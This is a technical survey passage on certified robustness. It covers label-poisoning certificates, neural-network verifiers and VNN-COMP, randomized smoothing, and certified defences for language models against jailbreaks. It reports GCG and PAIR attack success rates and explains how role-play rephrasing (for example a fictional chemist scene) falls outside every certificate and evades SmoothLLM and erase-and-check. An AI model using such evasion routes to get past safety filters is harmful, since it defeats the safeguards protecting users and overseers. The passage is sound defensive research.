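The vote count assumes that a single poisoned example can completely control a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. If each "cat" model in the example needs at least three changed labels before it votes "dog", an attacker needs at least 30 label changes to move ten votes. The prediction then survives 29 label changes instead of nine. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label changes each model can withstand. With ten models on CIFAR-10, half of the correctly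 classified images could withstand 219 label changes, while plain vote counting could never guarantee more than five.

Their upper and lower bounds on the number of changes nearly coincide, so a better proof or attack could barely improve them. However, the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler type of model, and is an approximation for networks of ordinary width. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) addresses more generally how loose such bounds are. If its conjecture is true, partition-and-vote with the most data-efficient learning method comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness.

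Other proofs analyse the training process itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* computes a region that contains every set of weights an attacker could produce, and applies the same calculation to poisoning, unlearning and private predictions. The region can grow so large that the bound becomes vacuous. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it exactly finds the most harmful permitted attack and proves that no other does more harm, so the lower and upper bounds meet, as they did for the heater. So far this works only for small linear models, with a fixed random seed and order of examples.

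Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend vote counting to language models by having the models vote on each token. They distinguish changing an answer from forcing a particular harmful one. Suppose 12 of 20 models vote to begin an answer with "Sorry", seven with "I" and one with "Sure". Three poisoned examples could make "I" win, but making "Sure" win would take seven, because it has to overtake both other words.

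The largest test used an ensemble of 500 small models trained on 50,000 examples to choose software tools. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to force a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, but running all the models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

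Ghitu and Wicker also attacked ensembles of 20 language models trained on human preferences between answers. For the model OLMo-1B, the plain vote count guaranteed that no nine poisoned examples could change the first token for 45.5% of prompts. The attack poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the model mention a chosen name. With "Tesla" as the name, it succeeded 34.2% of the time against a single model and 2.75% against the ensemble. These results don't bound the same harm, because the proof covers nine poisoned examples and a change to the first token, while the attack used far more examples and tried to make the model mention a name. With only 20 models, vote counting can't guarantee anything against an attacker who poisons a tenth of the data.

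## Small changes to an input: attacks against verifiers

An attacker without access to a model's training data may still be able to alter the inputs the finished model receives. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly with image classifiers. An attacker can change the answers of a great many trained networks by altering a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to see. For some networks, the lower and upper bounds on this harm are now less than one percentage point apart.

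### Robustness within a radius

A classifier f is *robust* at an input x within a radius r if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x. The distance is usually the largest change to any single number in the input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. A radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every one of these numbers by up to 8.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly. The harm quantity is the remaining share, the *robust error*. Attacks give a lower bound on it, and verifiers give an upper bound. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that robustness and provability are separate. A network can be hard to fool without offering any way to prove it, and a simple linear classifier may be easy to fool even though it is easy to analyse.

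The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the network's error changes with each number in the image, moves every number a small step in the direction that increases the error, and pulls back any number that has left the permitted range. It repeats these steps, often from several starting points. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Random noise of the same size rarely changes the network's answer.

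### Bounding two small networks by hand

The basic unit in most of these networks is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider the two-neuron network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1,

where a larger y is worse. PGD starting at x = 0.3 increases x until it reaches 1, which gives y = 1. This is the true maximum, because y is just the size of x without its sign.

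*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) carries the lowest and highest possible values through each operation. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum y lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is sound but loose, because IBP allows x to be 1 in one term and −1 in the other, the same mistake as in the first argument about the heater. Splitting the range at 0 removes this mistake. The second ReLU is zero when x is between 0 and 1, and the first is zero when x is between −1 and 0. In both cases y is at most 1, so the upper bound now equals the true maximum.

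*Linear relaxation*, the method behind the verifier CROWN, bounds each neuron's value with linear functions instead of fixed numbers. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives a bound of exactly 1, without any splitting.

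Lines don't always suffice. The network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

has the shape of a tent on the same range. It is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The second term now needs a lower line, α(2x − 1). With α = 0 the upper bound on y is 1, no better than with intervals. With α = 1/4, x cancels and the bound is 0.75, and no other slope does better. (The verifier α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.) Splitting at 0 again closes the gap. On the left half both ReLUs are zero. On the right half the first ReLU equals x, and α = 1/2 gives x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5.

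| Method | Upper bound, first network | Upper bound, tent |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1 |
| Intervals, split at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lines | 1 | 0.75 |
| Lines, split at 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| True maximum | 1 | 0.5 |

The attack can fall short on the tent too. The slope is zero at x = −0.5, so PGD starting there stays at y = 0.

### Branch and bound

For a classifier, the verifier bounds the score of the correct class minus the score of each rival. If all these differences stay above zero throughout the radius, no permitted change can alter the answer. When the first bound is too loose to show this, the verifier uses *branch and bound*. It picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem into the two cases and bounds each one again. It discards the cases it proves safe and keeps splitting the others, stopping early if it finds a real counterexample.

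Once every ReLU in a case has a fixed sign, the network is linear there and the bound is exact. Branch and bound is therefore complete, but it can take an extremely long time because 50 undecided ReLUs can produce 2^50 cases, about 10^15.

Nobody knows a method that avoids such growth on every network, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network can compute 1 minus the sum of these terms, which reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Values such as 0.5 could also make this output 1 when no choice of true and false values would, so a second output adds up the tent function of every variable. That sum is zero only if each variable is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier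 that can decide whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 can therefore solve 3-SAT. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, a verifier that was fast on every network would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the organisers know the right answers in advance.

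The construction also shows why attacks are easier to confirm than to rule out. Running the network once is enough to check a successful attack, but nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that no attack exists. This describes the worst case, though, and many networks are far easier to verify.

### Training to resist attacks and training to allow proofs

For each training image, the network's worst-case loss (its error under the most damaging permitted change) lies between two values that a developer can compute:

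loss under an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss calculated from proven bounds.

*Adversarial training* runs PGD on each image and trains the network to classify the altered version correctly, which reduces the value on the left. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but the training does not keep the proven bounds tight. Intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, leaving many ReLUs undecided. Branch and bound then runs out of time.

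How hard it is to prove a network robust depends partly on how the network is written. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided ReLUs. The robust error is unchanged, but a verifier with limited time may prove much less about the rewritten network.

*Certified training* reduces the value on the right instead. Oddly, the loose bounds from IBP work better for this than tighter ones, apparently because tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise. Training on IBP bounds alone lowers accuracy. One network trained this way classified 67.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a verifier certified 56.0% at a radius of 2/255. Newer methods mix the two losses so that the network can still be certified but loses less accuracy.

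Two papers from 2026 add a teacher to this mixture. Both first train a seven-layer network adversarially, then use it to guide a certified student of the same design. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains the student to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) instead trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal values just before the last layer.

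The table gives their CIFAR-10 results alongside those of the most robust model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially trained networks. The RobustBench figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which surveys 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 at 8/255 and does not cover a 2/255 track.

| Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | After AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Robust error |
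|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Melis and colleagues, teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | 0 of 10 images | At least 27.6% |
| 2/255 | Melis and colleagues, student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 31.6% to 34.9% |
| 2/255 | De Palma, teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% of 500 images | At least 26.7% |
| 2/255 | De Palma, student | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 29.4% to 35.6% |
| 8/255 | Melis and colleagues, teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | 0 of 10 images | At least 58.0% |
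| 8/255 | Melis and colleagues, student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 63.3% to 64.2% |
| 8/255 | De Palma, teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0 of 500 images | At least 58.4% |
| 8/255 | De Palma, student | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% | 63.6% to 65.0% |
| 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 93.6% | 75.3% | – | At least 24.7% |

Finding no certificates among ten images is weak evidence about a teacher. If the images were a random sample, the teacher's certified accuracy could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. De Palma's 500 images are stronger evidence for CIFAR-10. The results also depend on the radius and the data. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, De Palma's verifier certified 17.4% of images for the teacher at 1/255, compared with 32.6% for the student. The student's certified figure can be higher than its accuracy under AutoAttack, 32.3%, only because the certified figure covers the first 500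 images and the attack used the whole test set.

The gap for Melis and colleagues' student at 8/255 is tiny. Out of 10,000 test images, the network gets 4,631 wrong without any attack, and AutoAttack changes the answer on another 1,700. The verifier proves 3,584 safe. The other 85 are undecided, so the best possible attack could flip at most 85 more images than AutoAttack did. Such a direct measurement of an attack's strength is rare. It suggests that AutoAttack may also be close to the worst case on the teachers, but doesn't prove it, because the certified training may have made the student easier to attack well.

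A narrow gap is again a poor guide to how large the harm is. The student's robust error is almost exactly known and very high, and the network misclassifies 46% of clean images. The best RobustBench model misclassifies 6.4% of them and may have a far lower robust error, but the attack results don't rule out one near 100%. It is also a much deeper network than the seven-layer students, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. A developer choosing between them has to judge how likely it is that someone will find a much better attack. Even the RobustBench model gives up some accuracy for its resistance, with a clean accuracy 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

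The gap can also make it impossible to rank two networks by robustness. Ladner and colleagues include results for two networks trained with certified methods at 2/255. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. For the standard network, it certified 66.0% and timed out on 6.6%, so the robust error is between 27.4% and 34.0%. For a wider version, it certified 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%, so the robust error is between 25.4% and 39.7%. The wider network has lower certified accuracy but could still be more robust. Across six such networks, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

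### Networks with a built-in limit

Some networks need no separate verifier. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L × d. Suppose a classifier has L = 1, measured in ordinary straight-line distance, and gives its top two classes scores of 3.0 and 2.2. Its answer can't change if the input moves by less than 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. In general, this radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by (√2 × L), and computing it takes one run of the network. The guarantee is deterministic, unlike certificates that rely on random noise.

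For any standard feed-forward network, the product of its layers' constants is a valid L. This product is usually so large that the certified radius is useless, so designers build networks in which no layer can stretch distances. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such network, BRONet. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 81.6%, and its certified accuracy is 70.6% at a straight-line radius of 36/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. On ImageNet, which has much larger photographs and 1,000 categories, its clean accuracy is 49.3% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 is 37.6%.

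These radii measure straight-line distance, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones, which limit the change to each number. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 2/255 moves it a straight-line distance of about 111/255, so even a certificate at 108/255 doesn't quite cover every change allowed by a limit of 2/255 per number. SortNet, which uses the same idea with the largest-change distance, certifies 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, more than either student in the table, but only 56.9% at 2/255.

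The certificate also depends on the layers having the constant that the proof assumes. Lai and colleagues note that some earlier designs only approximate this constant, because they stop a calculation after a fixed number of steps. They report signs that such layers can exceed it. BRONet's layers use an exact formula instead.

### The verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem, or instance, combines a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A guess therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right. The organisers then rescale the scores so that each benchmark, a set of related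 instances, has equal weight.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in 2025 and 2026. The table gives its results on the regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants voted to include.

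| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Extended benchmarks | 9 | 6 |
| Instances resolved by α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 3,164 of 3,373 |
| Proofs | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| Counterexamples | 1,082 | 1,182 |

In 2026 the winner resolved 93.8% of the regular instances, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, resolved 92.1%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

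SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs PGD and then tries linear relaxation without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Some of this difference may come from network types that the tool couldn't handle. Still, a basic attack is enough for most instances that have a counterexample, while most of the proofs need a stronger method.

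The share of instances resolved depends heavily on how researchers choose them. For a benchmark of vision transformers (image classifiers that use the architecture of language models), the creators removed most images that PGD could attack and those that simple relaxation could certify. Other benchmark creators set short time limits to encourage speed. The overall 93.8% therefore does not estimate how likely a verifier is to succeed on a developer's own network.

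Network size is a similarly poor guide. The networks in both years ranged from 275 parameters, in a drone controller, to 138 million, in the image classifier VGG-16. But in some of the VGG-16 instances, the attacker could change only one pixel. The vision transformers had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because larger ones are too hard to verify. VaultGemma, which is small for a current language model, has a billion parameters.

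Under the rules, a tool that reports a counterexample must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it. A tool that reports a proof supplies only its verdict, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark therefore contains networks with planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, so that the organisers can catch a tool that wrongly declares these networks safe. In the long run, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

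### The harm behind the pixels

Few people worry about a change of 8/255 to a photograph's pixel values in itself. Whether the bounds are relevant to a more realistic harm depends on how a real attacker's options compare with the set of small pixel changes.

Someone who can upload any image file to a content filter can make every small pixel change and many larger ones. An attack that works within the radius still works, so the lower bound carries over. The upper bound doesn't, because the attacker can also crop the image, rotate it or cover part of it. For a camera whose sensor noise never exceeds the radius, the upper bound carries over because the certificate covers all of that noise. The lower bound doesn't, because the noise may never take the form that a successful attack requires. A person who puts tape on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount and can't control the others,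 so neither bound carries over.

A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that is confidently wrong about an image can have a certificate that it will give the same wrong answer for every similar image. Certified accuracy avoids this by counting only correct answers, but that requires test images with known labels, and a deployed network receives images without them.

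Some VNN-COMP benchmarks replace pixel changes with changes closer to those in ordinary use. In one, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to show that the classifier labels all of them correctly. The result applies to real slanted handwriting only as far as the generator imitates it well. Another benchmark covers small movements of an indoor robot's camera, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. It lets each pixel vary separately between its lowest and highest value during the movement, which includes many images that no camera position would produce. The guarantee is sound for those movements, but the extra images make it harder to prove.

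Properties of control systems can describe the harm much more directly. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so experts can write down which advice would be unacceptable. The properties concern the network's advice over whole ranges of those inputs. Verifying each property originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds.

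Text is harder to describe in this way. A benchmark called safeNLP tests small classifiers that recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, or asks a medical question. Its creators generate variants of a sentence with the same meaning, convert each into 30 numbers with a language model, and draw the smallest box that contains all the results. The verifier must then prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Much of the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase can fall outside it. The proof covers the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produces the numbers.

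## Certificates that rely on random noise

Deterministic verifiers must follow a network's calculations neuron by neuron, which becomes impractical for large networks. *Randomized smoothing* uses only the network's outputs. It adds fresh random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can barely alter the vote.

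### From private records to stable predictions

Noise-based certificates grew out of differential privacy. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as a database and each pixel as a record. If a randomised classifier is differentially private with respect to pixels, changing one pixel can change the distribution of its outputs only slightly. The same definition works for other limits on the attacker, such as a maximum straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

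Let s_A be the average score of the top class over the noise, and s_B that of its closest rival. Within the permitted distance, an attacker can lower the first to (s_A − δ)/e^ε at worst, and raise the second to e^ε × s_B + δ. The prediction therefore can't change if

s_A > e^(2ε) × s_B + (1 + e^ε) × δ.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, average scores of 0.8 and 0.2 pass this test because the right-hand side is 0.57, but scores of 0.7 and 0.3 fail it.

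This condition is sound but loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that anyone can prove from the same information. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image. If the original model gives the top class to a noisy copy with probability at least p, and p is above one half, the majority vote stays the same within a straight-line distance of

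σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The proof treats the attack as a hypothesis test:

1. The attacker moves the image by a distance r. The noisy copies now follow a normal distribution with the same spread, centred r away from the old one.
2. The analyst knows only that the model gives the top class to a share p of the old copies. The model could behave in any way that fits this fact.
3. In the worst case, the model gives the top class to exactly those images that are most typical of the old distribution compared with the new one. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test between two known distributions, these are all the images on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move.
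4. Under the new distribution, this worst-case model gives the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). That stays above one half as long as r is below σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The formula in the last step is the trade-off function that privacy accounting uses for Gaussian noise, with μ = r/σ. Heavy overlap between two distributions makes it hard for an attacker to change the vote, just as it makes it hard for one to detect a training record.

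With σ = 0.25 and p at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 2.33, which gives a radius of 0.58 on a scale where each number in the image runs from 0 to 1. Moving the image by 0.25 would reduce the top class's share of the vote to 91% at worst. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.58 covers changing all 3,072 numbers by 2/255, but not by 3/255. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 numbers, it doesn't cover changing all of them by even 1/255.

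The proof needs no assumptions about the model, so it works for networks of any size. Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about the model, because a linear classifier with the same p would change its answer just beyond the current radius. A real network may be stable much further out.

### What sampling adds and limits

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 new ones to compute a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence. To claim that p is at least 0.99, the network must assign about 99,100 of those 100,000 copies to the top class. Because the confidence level is 99.9%, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, unlike a certificate from a sound deterministic verifier. The theorem also assumes exact Gaussian noise,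 which computers only approximate.

The number of samples limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 99.993%, and the radius is 3.8σ. This cap applies even to a classifier that gives every image the same label, although no attack could change its output. A million unanimous samples would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ. Too few samples weaken the upper bound on harm, much as too few runs in a privacy audit limit the lower bound it can establish.

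The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original model. A tiny change to a certified image might still fool the original model, so the deployed system has to take the vote over noisy copies of every input. It can usually do this with fewer copies than certification needs. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause such refusals by bringing the vote near a tie, even with a change within the certified radius.

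### The cost in accuracy and computation

More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. The table shows the best settings that Cohen and colleagues found for each radius on 500 ImageNet test images. The robust error is at least the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong without an attack, and at most the share without a correct answer certified at that radius.

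| Radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 33% to 51% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 43% to 63% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 43% to 81% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 56% to 88% |

Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at this rate would take more than 1,500 processor-hours.

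Smaller radii need fewer samples. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) used 2,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, with σ = 0.5 and 95% confidence. At a radius of 0.14, smoothing certified 70.1% of the answers as stable. Of all answers, 56.1% were certified and correct, and 14% were certified but wrong. BRONet, the network with a built-in Lipschitz limit, certified 37.6% at nearly the same radius, but it needs only one run per image.

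Both 2026 papers try to avoid the repeated runs. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a quick test, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and set the threshold using a separate collection of images. Certification then takes one run, plus 50 for the vote that chooses the label. The test approves 56.1% of images instead of 70.1%. The guarantee is also weaker, because it allows the system to approve answers changed by an attack on up to 5% of inputs, on average. An attacker who can choose which image to alter may concentrate on that 5%.

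Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote from the clean image. Its certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing's, and after about 100,000 inputs it has saved as much computation as its training used. However, they calibrate the predicted radius on images from the same distribution as the test images. An image altered by an attacker doesn't come from that distribution, so the calibration doesn't guarantee the second network's answer on it.

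### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

Prompts consist of characters or tokens, so Gaussian noise doesn't apply to them directly. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) replaces, inserts or scrambles characters instead. It is designed for jailbreaks that append a strange string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. GCG, an automated attack that uses a model's gradients to search for such suffixes, succeeded 98% of the time against the language model Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. Randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters often stopped the attack from working.

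SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. If at most half are harmful, the system returns one of the harmless answers. Otherwise it returns a harmful one.

The guarantee assumes that the suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. The probability α that a copy has at least k such changes can be calculated by counting, as for coloured balls drawn from an urn. The probability that the defence succeeds is then the probability that at least half of N independent copies have at least k changes.

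In the tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Suppose SmoothLLM makes ten copies and replaces 16 characters in each with random ones from an alphabet of 100. If k is 8, α is 78% and the defence succeeds 99% of the time. If k is 12, α is 9% and the guaranteed success rate falls below 0.1%.

Image smoothing measures p on the input it receives, and the theorem then covers every nearby input. But k depends on the particular suffix and model. A developer can't measure it for an attack that nobody has tried, and an attacker doesn't have to use a fragile suffix. SmoothLLM's formula is therefore an upper bound on harm only for attacks that satisfy its assumption.

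In practice, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both models. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it also halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. SmoothLLM requires N answers to each prompt, and the noise makes ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

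### A guarantee fitted to known attacks

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working at some k. On Vicuna and Llama 2, the success rate of GCG and PAIR instead fell gradually and levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, the rate after k changes was about

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They therefore allow an attack to succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes. This ε is unrelated to the privacy parameter. The bound on α shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε. In their worked example, a developer accepts ε = 0.05, reads k = 6 off the fitted curve, and chooses ten copies to get a defence success rate of at least 95%.

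The new assumption is more realistic, but its numbers come from known attacks on two seven-billion-parameter models. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say developers must fit the curve again for other models and attacks. A stronger attack could have a much higher ε, and developers can't use the proof to find out in advance.

Averaging over attacks creates another problem. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any amount of noise and the other 95% always fail after six changes. The average success rate after six changes is then 5%. With ε = 0.05 and ten copies, the formula predicts that well under 0.1% of attacks get through. But 5% get through, however many copies the system makes, because the votes on a resistant suffix all go the same way. The formula would be valid if ε were an upper limit on each suffix's success rate, but an average can't establish such a limit.

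A proof that covers every permitted change also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A bound fitted to known attacks predicts how well the defence will work against similar ones, but a new attack can invalidate the bound.

### Erasing instead of adding noise

Erase-and-check gives the stronger kind of guarantee without noise. The procedure, introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It removes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and checks what remains after each removal. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

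If an attacker appends 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the 21 versions made by erasing 0 to 20 tokens from the end is the original request. A filter that recognises the original as harmful will therefore catch the attack, whichever tokens the attacker chose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the proof covers all 10^100 suffixes of that length without assuming anything about how they work.

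A developer can calculate the guarantee by testing the filter only on harmful requests without suffixes. Llama 2, as the filter, recognised 92% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. An attacker who appends up to d tokens to these requests can therefore get at most 8% of them past the filter. A smaller model trained for the task recognised all the requests. With up to 20 erased tokens, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts and the smaller model's version accepted 98%.

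The number of checks depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. Covering a 20-token suffix takes 21 checks, and covering one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 120-token prompt takes roughly 2,400. If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout a 100-token prompt, covering three of them takes about 167,000.

The proof requires the original request to stay intact. If an attacker replaces one of its words instead of inserting text, no erasure restores the original, so the proof doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to a request that the filter misses even when unaltered.

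### Hiding tokens from the model

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, also aim to cover replaced tokens. Their system makes many copies of a prompt, hides a random selection of the user's tokens from the model in each, and decides by vote whether to refuse. They also train the model to recognise harmful requests from the remaining tokens.

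The proof depends on ρ, the probability that a copy hides every token the attacker changed. In those copies, the model sees the same text as before the attack. In the others, the proof assumes that the attacker gets whatever answer they want. Refusals must therefore lead the vote by more than 2(1 − ρ), since each affected copy can move a vote from one side to the other.

Cheng and colleagues' recommended setting keeps 70% of the tokens. A single changed token then appears in 70% of copies, so ρ is 0.3 and the required lead is 1.4. But a lead can't exceed 1, so the proof doesn't cover even one changed token. If the model gave the attacker's answer in every copy that contained the changed token, the correct answer would lose the vote, and only an assumption about the model could rule this out.

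The printed theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, or 0.4 here, but this condition doesn't follow from the theorem's proof. The paper uses this lower threshold in its certification algorithm and reports a median radius of eight tokens. Even with that threshold, 100,000 unanimous samples at this setting could certify a radius of at most seven tokens.

The method can give valid certificates if it hides more of the prompt. With 10 of 100 tokens visible, the proof can cover up to six replacements, provided that nearly all copies lead to a refusal. But when the model saw only a tenth of the tokens, it scored 34.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 67.9% at the recommended setting. At the recommended setting, the defence still reduced GCG's measured success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. This is evidence about the attacks tested, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

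*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to calculate a valid bound for any defence that randomly alters text. The method is the discrete version of the hypothesis test for images. Each possible noisy text has one probability under the original prompt and another under the attacker's changed prompt. The worst-case model behaves safely on the texts that add the most to the original prompt's safety score and the least to the changed prompt's. Finding these texts is a knapsack problem, like filling a bag of limited capacity with the items that give the best value for their weight. The bound covers every prompt within a chosen distance of the original and assumes nothing about the model. The paper defines harm narrowly, as the model outputting the word "sure".

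### Rephrased requests

The table compares what the proofs for the different text defences cover.

| Defence | Prompt changes covered | Assumption about attacks | Rephrased request |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Added suffixes | Each fails once k of its characters change | Outside |
| Revised SmoothLLM | Added suffixes | Success after k changes stays below a fitted rate | Outside, except as far as developers fit the rate to similar attacks |
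| Erase-and-check | Any tokens added in permitted places, up to a limit | None, but the filter must recognise the original request | Outside |
| Hidden tokens, with the corrected condition | A few replaced tokens | None | Outside unless it replaces only a few tokens |
| Knapsack bounds | Any change within a chosen distance | None | Outside unless it is within that distance |

Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can ask for a scene in which a chemist explains the process to an apprentice. This prompt may share almost no words with the direct request, so it falls outside any certified radius in use around that request. It has no suffix to erase, and changing a few characters doesn't change its meaning. A certificate could cover such prompts only if researchers could define which texts count as rephrasings and prove a bound for all of them.

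In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources on six open-weight models. The prompts used role-play, invented scenarios and rewording. On average, they succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. Erasing more of each prompt made no difference to the average.

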